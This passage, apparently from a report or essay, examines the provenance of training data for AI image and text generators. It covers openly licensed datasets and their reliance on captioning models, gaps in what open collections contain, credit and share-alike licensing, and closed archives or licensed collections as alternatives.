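A dataset made entirely of open pictures can still depend on scraped ones. BLIP-2, the model used to caption CommonCatalog, was trained on LAION-400M. CommonCanvas also uses a text encoder trained on LAION data to interpret prompts. Meyer and colleagues say that Florence-2's makers used copyrighted material and disclosed little about it, and they would like to replace the captions Florence-2 generated. At the time, they knew of no captioning model trained only on public-domain works.

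The copyright risk from using BLIP-2's captions seems small, since they are short descriptions of new pictures. They do more harm to provenance. If BLIP-2 regularly mistakes one kind of object for another, every generator trained on its captions may learn the mistake, and an auditor can't trace it to a cause in the open dataset. The captions don't prevent an exact rerun, because the curator can save them with the pictures.

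Kandpal and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by excluding text generated by language models. They also built a new tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, from open data. But they transcribed the YouTube videos with Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, which was trained on audio from the web. Few large datasets are likely to be made without such models, so curators should at least name each model they used and its version.

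### What open collections leave out

Spawning trained its image generator, Public Diffusion, on public-domain and CC0 pictures. In the company's *A Fireside Chat with the Creators of Public Diffusion*, Jordan Meyer says the team found "something like 10 corgis" when it reviewed the data, too few for the model to have a real chance of learning what a corgi looks like. Spawning hoped that artists would fill such gaps by fine-tuning the model on their own pictures, and Meyer cites research suggesting that about 600 are enough to teach a new concept. The company planned to release the weights, but its Hugging Face page lists a dataset updated in July 2025 and no public models.

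Copyright lasts for decades, so public-domain collections contain many old paintings and few recent products. Museums in Europe and North America have digitised more than most others, so PD12M also over-represents Western subjects. CommonCatalog has more modern photographs, but they were about a decade old when the team used them.

Openly licensed text is also scarce in German, even though German is one of the better-documented languages. *The German Commons* (Gienapp, 2025), the largest collection of such text so far, has 154.56 billion tokens, less than 0.5% of the amount used to train Qwen3 8B. A developer who wants a good model in a smaller language may have to use scraped text or go without one.

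### Giving credit

Stricter rules about which licences to accept make a collection easier to use but smaller. Most Creative Commons licences require credit, and some also require people who adapt a work to share the result on the same terms, a condition known as share-alike.

| Dataset | Training pictures | Licences accepted | Must users give credit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PD12M | 12.4 million | Public domain and CC0 | No |
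| CommonCatalog | 67 million | Creative Commons, except those that forbid adaptations | Yes |
| GPIC | 100 million | Public domain, CC0, CC BY and "no known restrictions" | For the CC BY pictures |

A curator can give credit by storing each photographer's name with the picture, as GPIC does. It is much less clear what credit the maker of an image generator owes. A new picture of a lighthouse might draw a little on thousands of photographs, and no reliable method can identify them. Courts haven't settled whether a model trained on share-alike works must be shared on the same terms. PD12M avoids both questions by excluding works whose licences require credit or share-alike terms. KL3M excludes share-alike text, which left it with little except government documents.

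Someone who chose an open licence in 2010 probably wasn't thinking about AI training. The licence may allow it anyway, but a photographer who wanted to help bloggers find pictures could reasonably object to an image generator that competes with photographers.

### Closed archives and licensed collections

Most pictures from recent years aren't openly licensed, so a dataset builder who needs them has to find another arrangement, such as a closed archive, in which the holder keeps the files and lets approved outsiders run programs on them. The HathiTrust Research Center, a service for studying digitised library books, does this for works still under copyright. Researchers analyse the text on a secure virtual machine, and staff check the results before releasing them.

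Another option is to buy permission from a photo library and keep the collection private, as Adobe and Bria do for their image generators.

| | Open collection | Closed archive | Licensed private collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for using the works | Public licences or expired copyright | Usually a legal exception | Contract |
| Who can inspect the files | Anyone | Approved researchers | Usually only the company |
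| Who can repeat the training | Anyone with enough computers | Approved researchers, at the archive | The company, while its contract lasts |
| Recent subjects | Patchy | As good as the original collection | Depends on the library |

A closed archive would suit the two universities that wanted to repeat an experiment on LAION's pictures, because the second university wouldn't need its own copy. An outsider using the archive to check a company's model would also need proof that the company had trained on the archived files.

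The archive has to pay for storage and staff, and repeating a large training run there would take a lot of computing power. Its operator also decides who gets in, so a company running it could turn away its critics. An independent library would be a better host if copyright law lets the company hand over the files, but the photographer would still have no say and receive no payment.

A licensed collection does much more for photographers, although the permission is only as reliable as the library's records. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that about 5% of the pictures used to train Adobe's Firefly were AI-generated. Contributors had uploaded them to Adobe's stock library, and some came from Midjourney, which was trained partly on LAION's data. Adobe had a contract for those pictures, but customers who wanted a generator free of scraped material couldn't have discovered where they came from by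 inspecting the collection.

Licensed collections are also hard to reproduce. A second laboratory could buy the same kind of licence, but by then the library would have added some pictures and withdrawn others. If the contract requires the builder to delete its files after a few years, even the builder can't repeat the training.

These problems come from the contract's usual terms, which the parties can change. A builder could ask the library to let it keep the files for verification and show them to an independent auditor on the builder's own computers. The library would lose few sales, because the auditor wouldn't receive copies of the pictures. The builder might be less willing, since the auditor could find material that the builder had no licence to use.
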